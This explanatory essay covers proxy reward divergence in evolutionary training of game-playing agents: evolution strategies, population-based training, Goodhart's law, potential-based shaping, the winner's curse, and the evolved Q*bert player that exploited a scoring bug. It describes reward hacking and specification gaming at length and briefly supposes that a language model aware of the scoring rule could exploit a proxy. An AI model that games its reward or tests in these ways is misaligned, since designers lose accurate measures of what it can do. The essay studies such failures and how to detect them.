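# Proxy reward divergence in evolutionary training of game-playing agents

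## How players are evolved, and what their scores stand for

Evolutionary search builds game-playing programs without anyone writing down how to play. A computer makes many slightly different versions of a player, has each of them play, scores the results, and builds the next batch from the versions that scored best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection occur together, in a computer as well as in nature. Copying a data structure is replication, and random changes to the copy are variation. For selection, the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that turns a player's performance into a number, and breeds from the players that score highest.

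The true objective is what the designer wants from the player, such as winning against any opponent under the real rules. Nobody can compute it, because that would take games against every possible opponent. Training therefore uses a computable substitute, the proxy reward (in evolution also "proxy fitness"), which might be the average number of points over a few games against four stock opponents. The proxy and the objective often rise together, especially early on. Divergence occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true objective stays flat or falls. Researchers have long shared stories about it. Lehman and colleagues sorted 32 surprises from the field into four groups, including one for fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and another for bugs that evolution exploited before the programmers knew of them.

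### One generation, step by step

Suppose a population has a hundred players. The computer has each of them play a few games and reduces those games to one number, the player's fitness. It ranks the players by fitness and picks parents, say the top ten. Then it makes mutated copies of the parents until there are a hundred players again for the next generation. In this plain version of the loop, anything about a player's games that its fitness leaves out has no influence on whether it becomes a parent.

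What it means to mutate a player depends on what is evolving. Often it is the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine which move the network makes when it receives a given screen. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved networks with about 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games, using a method from the 1970s, the canonical evolution strategy (ES). It keeps a single list of parameters, θ, and repeats four steps:

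1. Draw λ noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_λ, each a list of normally distributed random numbers as long as θ.
2. For each noise vector, play one game with the parameters θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the mutation, and record the score.
3. Sort the noise vectors by score, best first.
4. Keep the top μ of them and move θ by their weighted mean:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\log(\mu+0.5)-\log j}{\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}\left[\log(\mu+0.5)-\log i\right]}$$

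The new parameters are the old ones plus a weighted average of the random changes that scored best. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used λ = 798 and μ = 50, so each generation discards 748 variants. The weights sum to one, with about 8% going to the best noise vector and about 0.02% to the fiftieth. They depend only on the order of the scores, so the top variant gets the same weight whether it leads by one point or a million.

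Other evolution strategies also use the low-scoring players. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) compute each step by weighting every noise vector by its score (in practice, by its rank). This uses random samples to estimate which direction raises the score.

The usual alternative to an evolution strategy (ES) is reinforcement learning, in which the player has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and the algorithm adjusts the policy using rewards received during play. A typical method tries random actions within a game and makes the ones that preceded reward more likely. An ES instead randomizes the parameters before the game starts and receives one number, the total score, when the game ends. Salimans and colleagues show that, with simple estimators, the statistical noise in updates based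 on random actions grows almost in proportion to the number of moves in a game, while the noise in ES updates does not. This makes ES attractive for long games in which early moves have late effects. The drawback is that the total doesn't record how the player earned the points, so an ES treats a thousand points from clearing levels the same as a thousand from circling one bonus item. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce unintended behavior, since its rewards are usually a proxy too.

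Population-based training (PBT) combines the two approaches. Many learners train in parallel by reinforcement learning or some other gradient method, while evolution acts on their training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for game players that periodically ranks the learners by their average reward over the last ten games. A learner in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random learner from the top 20%, then multiplies each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8 and continues training.

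This gives PBT two scores, one that the learners train on and one that decides who copies whom. Jaderberg and colleagues say the two need not be the same, although they should correlate, and give a toy example. The goal is to maximise 1.2 − θ₀² − θ₁², starting from θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9, but a learner can only train on a surrogate, 1.2 − h₀θ₀² − h₁θ₁², whose settings h may be wrong. With h fixed at (1, 0), the learner drives θ₀ to zero and never changes θ₁, so the surrogate reaches its maximum of 1.2 while the real quantity stops at about 0.4. Two learners with different wrong settings reach the true optimum if, every four steps, the one with the lower real quantity copies the other and then shifts its settings slightly. Most of the gain came from the copying. The method works here because the real quantity decides who copies whom, which may not be the case in a game.

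The third thing that evolves in the cases below is program code. Most random edits to code leave a program that does not run, so a large language model can make the edits instead. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) give the model a program, a short manual for the programming language and an instruction to change the program in ways that could improve it. They select programs with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps an archive divided into cells by behaviour. In each round, the algorithm picks a program from the archive at random, has the model mutate it, scores the result, and stores the new program if its cell is empty or if it outscores the occupant. Programs therefore compete only with others that behave similarly, so a mediocre program with an unusual style can survive and become the ancestor of a good one.

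Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolve complete strategy files of 500 to 1,700 lines. The language model returns a whole new file, the system checks that it is valid, the game simulator scores it, and a summary of its results against each opponent goes into the next prompt. This version therefore uses the score both to choose which programs become parents and to inform the next mutation, whereas methods that mutate with noise vectors generate them without using the score.

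### Why designers do not just count wins

Winning is usually what the designer cares about, and it is easy to record, but early in training it happens too rarely to be a useful fitness score. Suppose a random network wins one game in ten thousand and a generation consists of 798 games. Then about 92% of generations contain no wins. In those generations every variant scores zero, so the "top fifty" are chosen arbitrarily and the parameters drift at random.

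Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, describe a population in which all individuals perform equally poorly, so there is no fitness gradient and the search drifts into an uninteresting region. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) calls it the main cause of failure on complex tasks. Salimans and colleagues had a similar problem on Atari, where in some games their randomly perturbed networks kept taking the same action regardless of what was on the screen. They solved it by changing how the network normalised its inputs, which made the variants behave more diversely, without changing how the variants were scored.

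More often designers change the score. A shaped reward is a proxy that adds credit for intermediate steps, such as touching the ball or picking up the flag, so that a beginner who stumbles towards the flag outranks one who stands still. How much can depend on this shows in Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, who trained players of capture-the-flag in the video game Quake III. A baseline that received only the final win or loss learned nothing, and one with hand-tuned shaping reached a respectable level, though still below strong humans. (Both learned by reinforcement learning, so they show the problem of rare wins rather than a result about selection.)

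Shaping requires the designer to know in advance which steps lead to success, and Gomes and colleagues note that this knowledge is not always available. It also gives the player something to pursue other than winning. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), who trained simulated soccer players in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, warn that shaping can distort the objective and that even their own simple shaping rewards would produce degenerate behaviour if badly scaled. To address this, they used wins and losses for the evolutionary part of PBT and the shaped reward for the learning inside it.

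### Three reasons a high score can mislead

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats the designer's intention, as when an evolved player of the arcade game Q\*bert found a bug that gives points without any progress through the levels. Because this definition depends on what somebody intended, theorists have looked for a firmer one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. The proof concerns what is possible somewhere in that set, and a particular search may never come near the bad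 policies.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) supplies a threshold for "poor performance". It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy. In one example, the proxy is the average speed of cars in a traffic simulation. Self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while everyone on the ramps stands still, and the outcome is worse than ordinary human driving. For a game player, the natural base would be the program from which evolution started. The threshold is useful, but it reveals little about causes. A player could earn less true reward than its ancestor without exploiting anything, so two other sources of a gap need separate names.

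Noise is one reason a score can overstate how good a player is, even when the player isn't exploiting a flaw in the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had their best evolved network for the brick-breaking game Breakout play 30 games, each beginning with up to 30 idle moves. It averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, and they report that from some starting conditions it lost quickly with only a few points. Training scores each variant on a single game, so a variant can be selected as a parent because of a lucky start.

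The other is overfitting to familiar opponents. If fitness comes from games against the same few teams, a player can learn to exploit those teams' habits and little else. It plays fairly and its scores repeat reliably, but they do not carry over to unfamiliar opponents. Ratings have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player that always chooses rock earns a high rating if the tournament contains enough players that choose scissors.

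These causes need different checks. Playing more games against the same opponents will shrink a gap that comes from noise, and testing against new opponents will expose overfitting. Neither is sure to reveal a hack, because a trick that exploits the scoring rule may work in every game and against every opponent. Detecting a hack requires measuring something other than the proxy or looking at how the player earned its points.

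### Gauges and referees

A held-out gauge is a measurement that selection never uses, such as results against opponents reserved for testing. A referee score is a separate judge's verdict on how well or how fairly the player played. The judge may be an official competition, a stronger engine or a human reviewer. Both terms refer to how a measurement is used and imply nothing about its quality. A held-out gauge can be noisy or irrelevant, and it stops being held out once anyone uses it to choose parents.

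When Jaderberg and colleagues applied PBT outside games, to image generators, they selected on one automatic quality score as a proxy and reserved the field's standard score for evaluation, because selecting on the standard score might have overfitted the generators to it. Both scores were higher than in the best conventional run, with the proxy rising from 6.39 to 6.80 and the standard score from 6.45 to 6.89.

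In an invented example, a capture-the-flag player's score does not stand for the true objective, which is to win matches by capturing more flags than the other side. The shaped reward pays 0.1 each time the player grabs the enemy flag and 1.0 for each capture, and selection uses the average reward over games against four training opponents. The designer also records the player's win rate against five reserved opponents and how many of ten recorded games a human umpire accepts as a real attempt to play capture-the-flag.

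| Generation | Grabs and captures per game | Proxy: shaped points | Gauge: win rate, reserved opponents | Referee: games accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 and 1 | 1.5 | 30% | 10 of 10 |
| 60 | 8 and 2 | 2.8 | 55% | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 35 and 0.5 | 4.0 | 15% | 1 of 10 |

The shaping works as intended until generation 60. After that, some variant repeatedly drops the flag and picks it up again, collecting 0.1 each time, and outscores the variants that carry the flag home. By generation 100 the proxy has risen by more than 40% and the win rate has collapsed. The designer could not identify the cause from the gauge alone, because overfitting to the four training opponents might produce the same fall, but the umpire's verdict shows which it is. If the umpire had accepted all ten games, overfitting would be the more likely explanation. If the score of 4.0 had shrunk to 2.5 over two hundred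 further games against the training opponents, much of the apparent progress would have been luck.

The designer would have missed the problem by recording shaped points instead of wins against the reserved opponents. Those points would probably have risen too, because a player can earn just as many by repeatedly picking up the flag against unfamiliar opponents.

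## Why selecting on a proxy can lose the objective

Selection on a proxy copies the players with high scores, so it changes their real ability only to the extent that ability correlates with the score. Animal and plant breeders know this problem well, since breeding for one trait usually shifts others, and their calculations apply to game players almost unchanged.

### What happens to a trait that selection ignores

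The basic tool is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Researchers have since applied it to subjects ranging from the evolution of cooperation to the selection of music loops, according to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014). It gives the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathbb{E}[w_i\,\Delta z_i]$$

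Here zᵢ is player i's value of the trait, wᵢ is its number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δzᵢ is its offspring's average value minus its own. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), a paper on consciousness that uses the formula, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

Suppose the trait is a player's true win rate, and the top 10% of players on the proxy have ten offspring each (w = 10) while the rest have none (w = 0). The covariance is then the parents' average win rate minus the whole population's. The proxy affects this term only by determining which players become parents.

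How large is the difference? Suppose the relation between proxy and win rate is roughly a straight line, with correlation r, and let σ be the standard deviation of win rates in the population. A player one standard deviation above average on the proxy is then, on average, rσ above average in win rate. If the parents average i standard deviations above the population on the proxy, their expected gain in the objective is

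$$\text{gain} = r \cdot i \cdot \sigma$$

Breeders call i the selection intensity, and it rises as they select a smaller fraction. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses 1.76 for the top 10% and 2.06 for the top 5%. The apple breeders also had a proxy problem, because they could select on instrument readings of crispness but cared about how crisp the apples tasted. The usual breeding formula, as in *Genetic improvement of hip-extended scores in 3 breeds of guide dogs*, includes a factor for heritability because it predicts the offspring, while the simpler version above describes the parents.

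Take a population whose true win rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an i of about 1.75:

| Correlation r | Parents' gain on the proxy | Parents' gain in true win rate | Parents' average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.75 standard deviations | +14 points | 54% |
| 0.2 | 1.75 standard deviations | +3.5 points | 43.5% |
| −0.3 | 1.75 standard deviations | −5.25 points | 34.75% |

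The gain on the proxy is the same in every row, so a designer who plots only the proxy cannot tell which row applies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this exactly in a toy model of language-model training, without a game or an evolving population. The reward curves are identical across its settings, but a second trait follows a different path in each, and the covariance between the trait and the selection weights accounts for every step of that path. Stricter selection increases the loss when r is negative. Taking the top 5% in the last row would lower the objective by about 6.2 points instead of 5.25.

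The toy model has no transmission term because its trait values never change. In evolving players, mutation adds one, and it is usually negative because most random changes to a competent player make it worse. Suppose mutation lowers the average offspring's win rate by 2 points. With r = 0.2, selection adds 3.5 points, so the population still gains 1.5. With r = 0.1, selection adds only 1.75 points, so the true win rate falls slightly even though the proxy and the objective are positively correlated. Mutation also lowers the proxy score, but selection acts on the proxy at full strength and can offset the loss.

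### Why the correlation falls

A single measurement of r is not enough to predict a whole run. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the Price equation in its most abstract form lacks the information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. Each generation has its own r, and there are good reasons to expect r to drop over successive generations.

One reason is that selection uses up the variation that the proxy and the objective share. Suppose a player's score is its skill plus the points it earns from some irrelevant trick, that the two are independent, and that only skill wins games. At the start, skill has a standard deviation of 3 and the trick has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and skill is r = 3/√(9 + 1), or 0.95. The parents outscore the population by 5.5 points, of which 5 are skill. Many generations later,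 nearly everyone is competent and the standard deviation of skill has fallen to 0.5, while that of the trick is still 1. The correlation is now r = 0.5/√(0.25 + 1), or 0.45, and the parents outscore the population by 2 points, of which only 0.4 are skill. The score is still rising, but most of the increase comes from the trick.

The objective stalls when r, the correlation between the proxy and the objective, is near zero, and it falls when r turns negative. This happens when the behavior that raises the proxy also reduces wins, as dropping and re-grabbing the flag did in the hypothetical capture-the-flag game. Until a mutant starts doing this, agents that grab the flag more often also capture it more often. A few generations later, high scorers differ from low scorers mainly in how much time they waste on re-grabbing the flag.

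Breakdowns like these are examples of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen:

- In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This happens with any inexact proxy, but in its simplest form, where the error is random noise, the selected players are still better than average.
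- In the extremal kind, selection moves the population into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the flag-dropping mutant. The difference may have been too small to notice in ordinary play, which makes this kind hard to anticipate.
- In the causal kind, somebody acts on the proxy without acting on what connected it to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the students' grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder case: longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, yet picking answers for their length need not improve them.
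- In the adversarial kind, an agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy. This hardly applies to a network whose weights mutate at random, which has no information about how anyone scores it. It could apply when a language model that knows the scoring rule writes the player's code.

The harm from selecting the highest scorers depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple case where the proxy equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the harm is slight. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, which are the players that selection breeds from. A scoring bug that occasionally awards an enormous number of points would produce errors roughly of this sort.

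Designers who have some measure of the objective can track its correlation with the proxy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a detector that raises an alarm when the correlation over 50 time steps drops more than 0.5 below its level early in training. It was one of six detectors that together found 81.7% of the hacking episodes in a set labelled by experts, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Those results are for reinforcement learning. In evolutionary training, the correlation to track is the one across players within a generation. A correlation across generations can stay high for a long time just because both quantities improved early in the run.

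### Shaping that nobody can exploit

In the flag game, a capture earns 1.0 and a grab earns 0.1. A player that grabs the flag once and takes it home scores 1.1, while a player that grabs it 15 times without a capture scores 1.5, and 12 grabs would be enough to beat 1.1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same risk in soccer, where a player rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over.

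The obvious repair is to charge as much for dropping the flag as for picking it up. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general method in 1999, potential-based shaping. As Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the designer gives every game state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and pays a bonus for each move from s to s′:

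$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the bonus is just the rise in potential, and a player that goes round in a circle gets nothing for it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over a game of N moves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

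The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. In a game of three moves with γ = 1, the bonuses add up to (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂), which equals Φ₃ − Φ₀.

The final potential can still do damage. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 points with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 points with a potential of 10. Unless γ is very small, the shaped reward favours the worthless one. The cure is to set the potential to zero wherever a game ends. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every player if every game starts from the same position. (With random starts it varies from game to game, which adds noise unless all players get the same starts.)

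If the potential in the flag game is 0.1 while the player carries the flag and 0 otherwise, fifteen grabs add 1.5 to the reward and fifteen drops subtract 1.5, so the exploit no longer works. A capture gives 1.0 in total, because the 0.1 added by the grab is subtracted when the flag leaves the player's hands.

Potential-based reward shaping adds the same constant to every agent's total return, so it leaves their ranking unchanged and can neither harm nor help selection. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the order of returns stays the same for all policies, and *EvIL* (2024), a paper on evolution strategies, uses a variant in which the bonuses sum to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when agents are rewarded only for reaching the goal, all episodes that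 miss it have the same return, so returns don't show which ones came close. If 798 variants all fail to capture the flag, they tie, just as they would without shaping.

Reinforcement learning can benefit from the same bonus because it uses rewards move by move. Wiewiora proves that, for a common family of methods, a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials included in its initial estimates of each state's value. This head start doesn't help a method that receives only the total. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) adds that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential, whereas many current methods revise their guidance during training. Revising the potential between generations doesn't affect selection on totals, as long as every agent in a generation has the same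 potential.

Any shaping that does help such selection must therefore change a ranking, if only by breaking ties.

### Whether any proxy is safe

Selection on average score can favor a player that never captures the flag, even if every game with a capture outscores every game without one. Suppose a designer wants grabs only to break ties, and so pays 0.1 for the first grab in each game and nothing for later ones. Player A captures the flag in 5% of its games and never reaches it in the others, for an average of 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055. Player B grabs the flag in every game but never brings it home, for an average of 0.1, so selection prefers B.

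A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that adjusting the numbers will not remove this problem. It applies to the set of all stochastic policies and to any smaller set that contains an open set, meaning a region where one can change the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving it. On such a set, two non-constant rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all the policies identically. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking, but a proxy that guides selection by changing the ranking must reverse at least one pair. This is still true among nearly optimal players, or players that nearly always make the same move in the same position, because those sets also contain open sets.

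A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If each policy is a point in the space of these visit counts, policies with equal reward lie on parallel planes. Unless the proxy's planes are parallel to the objective's, moving in some direction increases the proxy and decreases the objective.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-constant proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops when two policies first come out equal. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a pair among the eight combinations, but one that counts only the attic does, because it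 ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, which makes it constant, so no proxy of this kind exists for a population of two.

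A generation of a hundred players is a finite set, so a harmless proxy will almost always exist for it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's own proxy is harmless, and checking would require the true ranking, which the designer lacks. The next generation also contains new players, and a single mutant can create a pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Players that always make the same move in the same position form a finite set in any finite game, so a harmless proxy exists for them throughout the search, but the only difference between its ranking and the true one may be a tie.

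Unlike a single reward function, selection can rank players by captures and use grabs only to break ties. This puts A ahead of B if each player's capture rate is known. In a ten-game test, however, A has a 60% chance of capturing nothing, and then B wins the tie-break.

### The luckiest of fifty players

Luck also inflates the top-scoring player's score. Suppose fifty players all have a true win rate of 0.5 and each plays 15 games. The standard deviation of a player's observed win rate is √(0.25/15), or about 0.129. The highest of fifty draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best player appears to win 0.5 + 2.25 × 0.129, or about 0.79 of its games (0.78 if calculated exactly for whole numbers of wins). With 100 games each, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the best player appears to win about 0.61 of its games.

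This is the winner's curse. Each player's record is a fair estimate of its strength, but a record selected for being the highest tends to be an overestimate. If the champion plays another 15 games, its expected record in them is 0.5. The effect grows over many generations. After twenty generations of fifty such players, the best of the thousand records averages about 0.89. A chart of the best score so far would therefore appear to show steady progress even if the population had not improved.

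Real populations contain better and worse players. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, the top scorer among fifty players appears to win 81% of games after 15 games each, but really wins about 54%. After 100 games each, the top scorer appears to win 66% and really wins about 58%. Noise lowers r in the earlier formula, to 0.36 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, which weakens selection. Very short tests, like the unreliable three-game scores in the maritime capture-the-flag project below, weaken it further. But independent noise cannot make r negative, so luck alone does not lead selection to favour worse players.

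It can also be corrected. *Embedded Agency* remarks that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the 15-game case, only 13% of the variation in records (0.36 squared) comes from real differences between players. A designer who knows this can shrink the champion's 31-point lead to 13% of that, about 4 points, and get the right answer, 54%.

### When the gauge picks the champion

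A held-out gauge is free of this bias only while nobody uses it to choose between players. Suppose the designer saves the champion of each of fifty generations, has each play 100 games against reserved opponents, and releases the one with the best result. If all fifty have a true win rate of 0.5 against those opponents, the released player's gauge reading will average 0.61, by the same arithmetic as before. This happens even though the gauge had no part in the breeding. Stopping a run at the generation where the gauge peaked introduces the same bias. The bias grows with the number of candidates the designer compares. With two instead of fifty, the reading would average about 0.53.

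More games per champion reduce this error, but they do not remove the luck in the choice of reserved opponents. Suppose a player's win rate against any one opponent typically differs from its overall win rate by 15 points, because some styles suit it and others don't. Averaged over five reserved opponents, the difference is typically 15/√5, or 6.7 points. If fifty champions each had an overall win rate of 50%, the best of them would seem to win about 65%, however many games it played. In practice the bias would be smaller, because successive champions are relatives and share many quirks. The designer can avoid this bias by choosing the champion on one set of opponents and measuring it on a fresh set, provided the designer accepts the second result whatever it is.

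## Q*bert: an evolved player finds a scoring bug

Retesting a champion on fresh games corrects for luck, but not for a trick that also works in those games. In the Atari experiment by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, one network scored nearly a million points at Q\*bert by exploiting a bug. The player in Q\*bert hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, and completes the level by changing them all. The main enemy is Coily, a purple spring that chases the player. A player who jumps off the pyramid normally loses a life.

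### Eight games, three runs each

The team chose eight games of varying difficulty and trained three times on each. The 798 variants in each generation chose their moves from the last four processed images of the screen. A run took ten hours on 400 processors. Games lasted at most 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, and continued after the player lost a life, because the team wanted the networks to be able to learn strategies that span several lives. The final network from each run then played 30 fresh games with varying numbers of idle moves at the start. These are the average scores:

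| Game | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 5,879 | 5,331 | 4,581 |
| Beam Rider | 1,591 | 965 | 704 |
| Breakout | 106 | 80 | 13 |
| Enduro | 87 | 77 | 69 |
| Pong | 21 | 11 | −10 |
| Q\*bert | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| Seaquest | 2,850 | 1,203 | 947 |
| Space Invaders | 2,186 | 1,685 | 1,648 |

In some games evolution got stuck in what Chrabaszcz and colleagues call local optima, solutions that are better than anything nearby but far from the best. Most of the networks for Seaquest, a submarine game, dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until they run out of oxygen. In Enduro, a racing game, they accelerate down the middle of the road and bounce off the cars in front. Both strategies are hard to escape because they score much more than random play. The networks play badly and their scores are low, so neither game is a case of divergence.

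Alien and Space Invaders are harder to classify. The best Space Invaders network hits every mother ship, a target that occasionally crosses the top of the screen. In Alien, the network picks up an item that makes it invincible, then goes to where enemies appear and eliminates them for points, but it cannot detect when the invincibility ends. Some reinforcement learning experiments clip rewards so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they write that their networks pursued large rewards "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective".

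### Two ways to score without advancing

One evolved Q\*bert player gathers some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the player collects the points for the kill, and the cycle starts again.

In their February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the kill earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the lost one. They corrected this in the version published at a conference that July, explaining that the trick relies on a known bug and that the game does not count the jump as a lost life. Ending each game at the first lost life would therefore not prevent the trick, although it would have if the first explanation had been right.

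Human players had found much the same trick. Atari Compendium, a website that lists bugs in Atari games, describes a version in which the player jumps off to the right of the top of the pyramid with Coily close behind. This allows the player to roll the score counter over at 100,000 without leaving the first pyramid. The network jumps off the left side instead.

The bug behind the record was new to the researchers. After a particular sequence of moves, the network completes the first level but the game does not advance to the next. The cubes blink, the network hops around apparently at random, and the score rises rapidly until time runs out. The total came close to a million and would probably have been higher with a longer time limit. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, put the previous best score at around 24,000. They add that the game's counter only goes up to 99,999,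 so it rolls over many times during the exploit.

In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player reported reproducing the bug on a real console, although some Atari enthusiasts suspected a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the console. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also mention such a reproduction in their conference paper. According to Atari Compendium, a player repeating the network's moves must pause slightly before the first jump after completing the level. Otherwise, a red Coily appears and the round ends normally. Another player in the thread remembered triggering the bug by accident years before, without noticing any extra points. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, says in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the arcade version probably would not behave this way.

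Nobody has confirmed the cause. In 2020 a contributor to a thread begun by LS650 (2018) suggested that Coily ends up one row below the pyramid, where the program keeps writing Coily's position into the memory cell that counts down the end-of-level bonus. The countdown would then never reach zero, so the level would never end. If this untested theory is right, the network was collecting the end-of-level bonus while stuck in the level.

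### What the average conceals

*Canonical ES Atari*, the team's code page, reports that the network triggered the bug in 8 of the 30 fresh games and advises users to rerun the program until the bug appears. With so few games, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

The mean of 263,242 and the reported standard deviation of 433,050 imply that the eight successful games earned a little under a million points each and the other 22 averaged a few thousand, so no game scored near the mean. That average of a few thousand is well below the 16,673 points that the network from the middle run earned in almost every game. The team also trained networks with the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, and the best of these scored 12,775 at Q\*bert in all 30 games. It would have beaten the record holder in about three games out of four. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared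 the two strategies with a rank-based statistical test, which ignores how far apart the scores are.

Selection by rank likewise limits the influence of a single freak score, but it does not protect against a trick that many variants share. Once 50 of the 798 variants, about 6%, trigger the bug in their training game, they fill all 50 parent slots, and the other variants have no effect on the update.

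### Why thirty fresh games did not expose it

The 30 games tested whether the network could repeat its score, and it did in about a quarter of them. But the test used the same score that selection had used, so each appearance of the bug would have counted as excellent play, even over 3,000 games.

The test games also varied little. After the first hour of training, each of the three Q\*bert networks got the same score in all 30 of its test games (8,000 points for one network, 6,625 for another and 5,850 for the third). The idle moves at the start of the games did not affect the scores, so each network in effect played the same game 30 times.

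The huge standard deviation suggested that something unusual was happening, but it was ambiguous evidence. The best Breakout network also had a standard deviation larger than its mean, just because its play depended on the starting position. A count of completed levels would have been more useful, because the record games never got past the first level and would have shown a high score with a low level count.

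People found the exploits by watching the networks play, and Lehman and colleagues recommend that anyone who evolves behaviour in a simulator do the same. This works only if the viewer sees a game in which the exploit appears. Someone who picked three of this network's games at random would have had a 39% chance of missing the bug. Choosing the highest-scoring games avoids that problem here, but it would not help with an exploit that earned ordinary scores.

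### Whether exploiting the score is hacking

Chrabaszcz and colleagues treat the exploits as a success, listing them among the paper's contributions as evidence that a basic evolution strategy can find novel solutions and reach unprecedented scores. In response to Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018), one reader objected that the program had won by the rules as it discovered them, and another compared it to speedrunners, who use glitches to finish games as fast as possible.

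In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that both views can be right, depending on the purpose. If Atari games are a benchmark for learning algorithms, the task is to get a high score, and exploiting a loophole is a good sign because it shows that the algorithm can find unusual solutions. If the goal is the designer's intended outcome, the same ingenuity is a problem. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with a famous winning move by the Go program AlphaGo at the desirable end, and say there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

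This is persuasive as far as the word "hacking" goes. The blinking pyramid is a problem only for someone who wants a good Q\*bert player rather than the largest possible score. But people usually treat a benchmark score as evidence that an algorithm can learn difficult games, and the Q\*bert record is poor evidence of that. The network's average score was about ten times the previous best, yet in most of its games it scored less than rivals with far lower averages. A researcher can accept the million points as legitimate, but then can't use them to measure how well the network plays.

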